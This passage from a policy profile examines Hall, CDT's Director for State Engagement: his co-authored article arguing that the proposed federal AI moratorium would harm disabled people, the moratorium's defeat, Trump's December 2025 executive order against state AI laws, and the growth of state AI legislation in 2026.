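CDT advertised the post on November 27, 2024. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *State Engagement Lead* (2024), the organization had historically focused on the federal government and wanted to expand in the states, where policymakers were writing more of the important technology rules. Hall was writing as its state director by June 19, 2025. No source gives his starting date or his reasons for leaving NTIA. His FOSI biography calls him Director for State Engagement, which differs from the advertised title, but the duties match so closely that this is almost certainly the job he took.

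The job is mostly coordination. CDT has separate teams for consumer privacy, AI governance, elections, government surveillance and other subjects. The state lead tracks bills around the country, decides with those teams which ones deserve attention, and gets to know legislators of both parties and the groups that lobby them. The lead also builds coalitions, helps CDT stay within the lobbying limits for charities, and reports to its chief executive. Because the subject teams supply much of the expertise, one of them may have contributed more than Hall to a CDT letter about, for example, a chatbot bill.

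CDT asked for at least five years' experience in technology policy, state policy or a mix of the two. Hall had about ten years in technology policy, but his biographies mention no job in state government or state advocacy. By January 2026 he had at least the beginnings of a team. CDT was looking for a lawyer or policy specialist to report to the Director for State Engagement, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *State Engagement Senior Policy Counsel* (2026). The job was in Washington, but CDT would consider exceptional candidates elsewhere, "particularly in California."

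### The article against the moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing the AI moratorium. For ten years, it would have barred states and local governments from enforcing, but not from passing, laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (software that makes or shapes decisions about people), with limited exceptions.

*The Proposed AI Moratorium Will Harm People with Disabilities. Here's How* (Aboulafia and Hall, 2025) describes what the moratorium would mean for disabled people. Ariana Aboulafia leads CDT's project on disability rights in technology policy, so much of the evidence probably comes from her field, but Hall endorsed all of it as co-author.

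Their first example was hiring, where earlier CDT research had found that automated tools such as video interviews and personality tests are disproportionately likely to screen out disabled applicants. A tool that scores speech or facial expression could mark down someone with a stammer or facial paralysis who would do the job well.

Facial recognition often fails for people with facial differences and people who are blind or have low vision, partly because developers train it on data that includes too few of them. Some schools use it in exam software and some transport systems for security, so a failed match can keep a person from taking a test or boarding a plane. Hall had written about such failures in his dissertation, where he focused more on how they gave officials discretion.

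Some landlords use software that scores applicants and may count medical debt against them. Disabled people are twice as likely to have past-due medical debt, so the score can make it harder for them to rent a home even if it doesn't use disability as a factor. Aboulafia and Hall also mentioned surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price. They said less about how it hurts disabled people, but noted that several states were considering bills to regulate it.

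These harms are plausible, but they count against the moratorium only if state laws add something to federal law. The Americans with Disabilities Act already prohibits disability discrimination in employment, and the moratorium would not have changed that. Aboulafia and Hall accepted that the act gives people some legal recourse but called state regulation "a vital avenue for harm mitigation." The best reason to agree with them is that people rarely challenge a decision if they don't know that software made it. Some of the state measures they defended deal with telling job applicants about AI or making its use in housing more transparent. An applicant who knows about the software can ask for an accommodation or find a lawyer, which makes it much easier to use the federal law.

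They relied on a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes blocking state AI laws, for the moratorium's effect on particular statutes. The group judged that the moratorium would "likely" void two of them. Illinois HB 3773 bars employers from using AI to hire or manage staff if this results in discrimination against a protected group. Colorado's SB 24-205 requires transparency about "high risk" AI systems, such as those that could lead to discriminatory outcomes. The group was very probably right about both, since the moratorium covered laws that single out AI, as each of these does.

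### Were general laws at risk too?

Aboulafia and Hall went further and argued that the moratorium appeared to endanger "general purpose" consumer protection and civil rights laws whenever a case involved AI. They said this would leave companies "truly unaccountable" for the harm their systems cause. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that technology-neutral rules would survive the moratorium.

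The text of the House bill mostly supports Thierer. It exempted requirements in generally applicable laws if a state imposed them in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions. For example, a state ban on racial discrimination in renting applies equally whether a landlord scores applicants with a machine-learning model or a paper form, so the state could probably still have enforced it. Illinois would have lost its special rule on AI in hiring but would probably have kept its older ban on job discrimination.

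The text makes this probable but not certain, however. Some AI products have no obvious non-AI counterpart, and a company under investigation could have argued that a general law, as the state applied it, had become a regulation of AI. Even a weak argument can delay a case for years. A later Senate compromise would have made this problem worse, because it protected general laws only if they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Aboulafia and Hall were right that general laws faced some risk, but "truly unaccountable" was too strong, given the exception and the federal laws that would have stayed in force.

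### What happened to the moratorium and the Colorado law

In the Senate, the moratorium's supporters tied it to money from BEAD, the federal program that pays states to build internet networks. Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, concluded that the wording probably put the whole program at risk. After a backlash, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cosponsored a five-year compromise, but then turned against it, saying it could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives." The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

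There is no evidence that the article affected the vote, and Blackburn's stated reasons had little to do with disability. Aboulafia and Hall had argued for removing the provision from the bill because of "significant procedural issues," but senators removed it because they opposed it.

They were more accurate in predicting that supporters would try again in legislation that Congress could not easily refuse to pass. On November 20, 2025, congressional Republicans tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill (Bullock, *AI Federalism*, 2025). Congress declined to enact that one too, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). The prediction came true within about five months, though it wasn't a difficult one, since legislators often attach unpopular measures to bills that have to pass.

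The Illinois law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. Colorado has repeatedly had trouble putting its law into force. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024, but by May 2025 a spokesperson said Polis supported the House moratorium, which would have blocked it. That summer, a special legislative session failed to agree on changes, and the state postponed the law to June 2026. In July 2026, AI Law Tracker listed the date as January 1, 2027, though the website is a weak source for a legal deadline and Colorado's own records would be more reliable. The law has also been the subject of a court fight, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 explainer from Addicting Info, a new website.

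Colorado's difficulties show that a state can weaken or delay its own AI law without any order from Congress, a possibility Aboulafia and Hall did not consider in their article. This doesn't show that they were wrong about the moratorium.

### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, after a second attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order instructs federal agencies. A president generally cannot use one to override state law, and this order does not purport to, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The order relies on lawsuits and money instead.

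The order directs the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force of government lawyers who would challenge state AI laws in court. They would have to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. They could argue that a state is regulating interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. But state laws often affect businesses elsewhere, and in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though most of those farmers were in other states. MacKenzie reports in *President Signs Preemption Executive Order* that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts."

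The order also directs the commerce secretary to tell states that they could lose some BEAD money if their laws conflict with national AI policy. NTIA, Hall's former agency, runs BEAD. It is doubtful that the department has the authority to add this condition by itself. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* points out that Senator Ted Cruz's bill was mainly an attempt to impose the same restriction by statute, which suggests that the department lacked the power. Still, a state waiting for broadband money might prefer not to challenge the condition in court.

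Hall commented on the order the next day in States Newsroom's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025). He said it could worry lawmakers who feared retaliation from the administration, and that there was "no doubt" it was intended "to chill any actual oversight, accountability or regulation." But he could not imagine that legislators would stop trying to protect their constituents.

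The word "any" is too strong. The order made exceptions for a few subjects, including child safety, and the White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers. Its stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to WLF (2026), a commentary on a legal foundation's blog, and a light standard is still regulation. "Chill" is much more accurate, because the order could not cancel any state law and could work quickly only if legislators feared a lawsuit or a loss of money. No national standard existed yet, so a state that backed down would have been left with less regulation and nothing to replace it.

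### Did states keep legislating?

Hall's prediction about legislators has held up well. In 2025, 38 states adopted AI measures. In June 2026, states were considering more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). Brennen (2026) reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that by July 1, more than half the states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws that term. In December, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, also described expanding state regulation and bipartisan interest in it, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

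Some Republicans opposed federal limits on state AI laws from the start. The story that quoted Hall also reported a letter against such limits from 280 state lawmakers of both parties. Representative Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican who helped write the letter, agreed with Trump about overregulation but wanted to keep the power to protect constituents.

The order's chilling effect is harder to measure. The federal government seems to have done little to carry out its threats in the first six months. In mid-June 2026 the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. But a threat can deter states without being carried out. In Utah, a House committee unanimously approved an AI transparency bill, but the bill did not get a final floor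 vote. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public test of the order's effect on state legislation. Part of the bill dealt with child safety, which people had thought was exempt from the order.

State lawmakers have also moved away from broad bills that would hold developers responsible for bias and toward narrower ones, such as limits on how chatbots interact with children. The Associated Press linked this shift to governors who vetoed or derailed earlier bills they considered too onerous for the industry. That explanation fits Colorado, where the trouble began before the order. The order may have discouraged some bills, but there is little sign that it changed the overall direction of state legislation.

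This retreat matters for Hall's June article, which was mostly about discrimination. A legislature can pass many AI laws without helping a disabled applicant whom a hiring tool has rejected. Counting new laws is therefore a better way to test his December prediction than to judge whether states are dealing with the harms he described.

### The argument for one national rule

Industry groups supported the order because they want a single set of rules. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade association, called it a step toward "smart, unified federal policy" instead of red tape. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said that a patchwork of state laws would make innovation very hard, and that growing threats to national defense and cybersecurity require a centralized approach. Trump said that companies could not seek approval from 50 different sources while competing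 with China.

This argument is based on a real cost. A company that sells one hiring tool nationwide may have to meet several definitions of "automated decision" and write a different notice for each state. If it builds the tool to satisfy the strictest state, that state's legislature has in effect set the rule for everyone else. A startup may not be able to afford the lawyers for this work, though a large developer can.

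But the number of bills is poor evidence of how serious the problem is. About 150 AI-related bills became law in 2025, far fewer than the 1,500-plus under consideration the next year, and two laws on the same subject don't necessarily conflict. For the most advanced models, state laws have been converging. New York amended its law to align closely with California's, and Illinois then followed the same template, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. Engine, which represents startups, is still worried, because rules written for the largest models also affect the small companies that build on them. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which wants strong protections for children, concluded in April that state AI regulation was "not the dire 'patchwork'" that the administration claimed.

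Even if the patchwork is expensive, that is a reason for a good federal law more than for a moratorium. A moratorium would have left companies with fewer state rules to follow without giving the people those rules protect anything in return. Blackburn made a similar point when she said Congress should first pass its own protections for children and privacy. A federal bill that both sets standards and overrides state laws is a more serious proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of such a bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026, but key members of both parties criticized it harshly.

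Hall didn't say in either statement what he thinks of that kind of bargain. The article doesn't discuss the cost to companies of following many state laws, and in December he talked only about the order. Even if he wrote the warning about a patchwork in NTIA's 2018 privacy request, it wouldn't contradict these statements, since someone can want a uniform national law and still oppose blocking state laws before one exists.

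### Statements in 2026

A search found no testimony, articles or press quotations by Hall from 2026. His latest dated statements found on state AI laws are the quotations of December 12, 2025. He may well have spoken at hearings or private meetings since then, as his job involves dealing with legislators and representing CDT, and small state outlets and committee records are easy to miss. His views on the big state subjects of 2026, such as chatbots for children and age verification, remain unknown.
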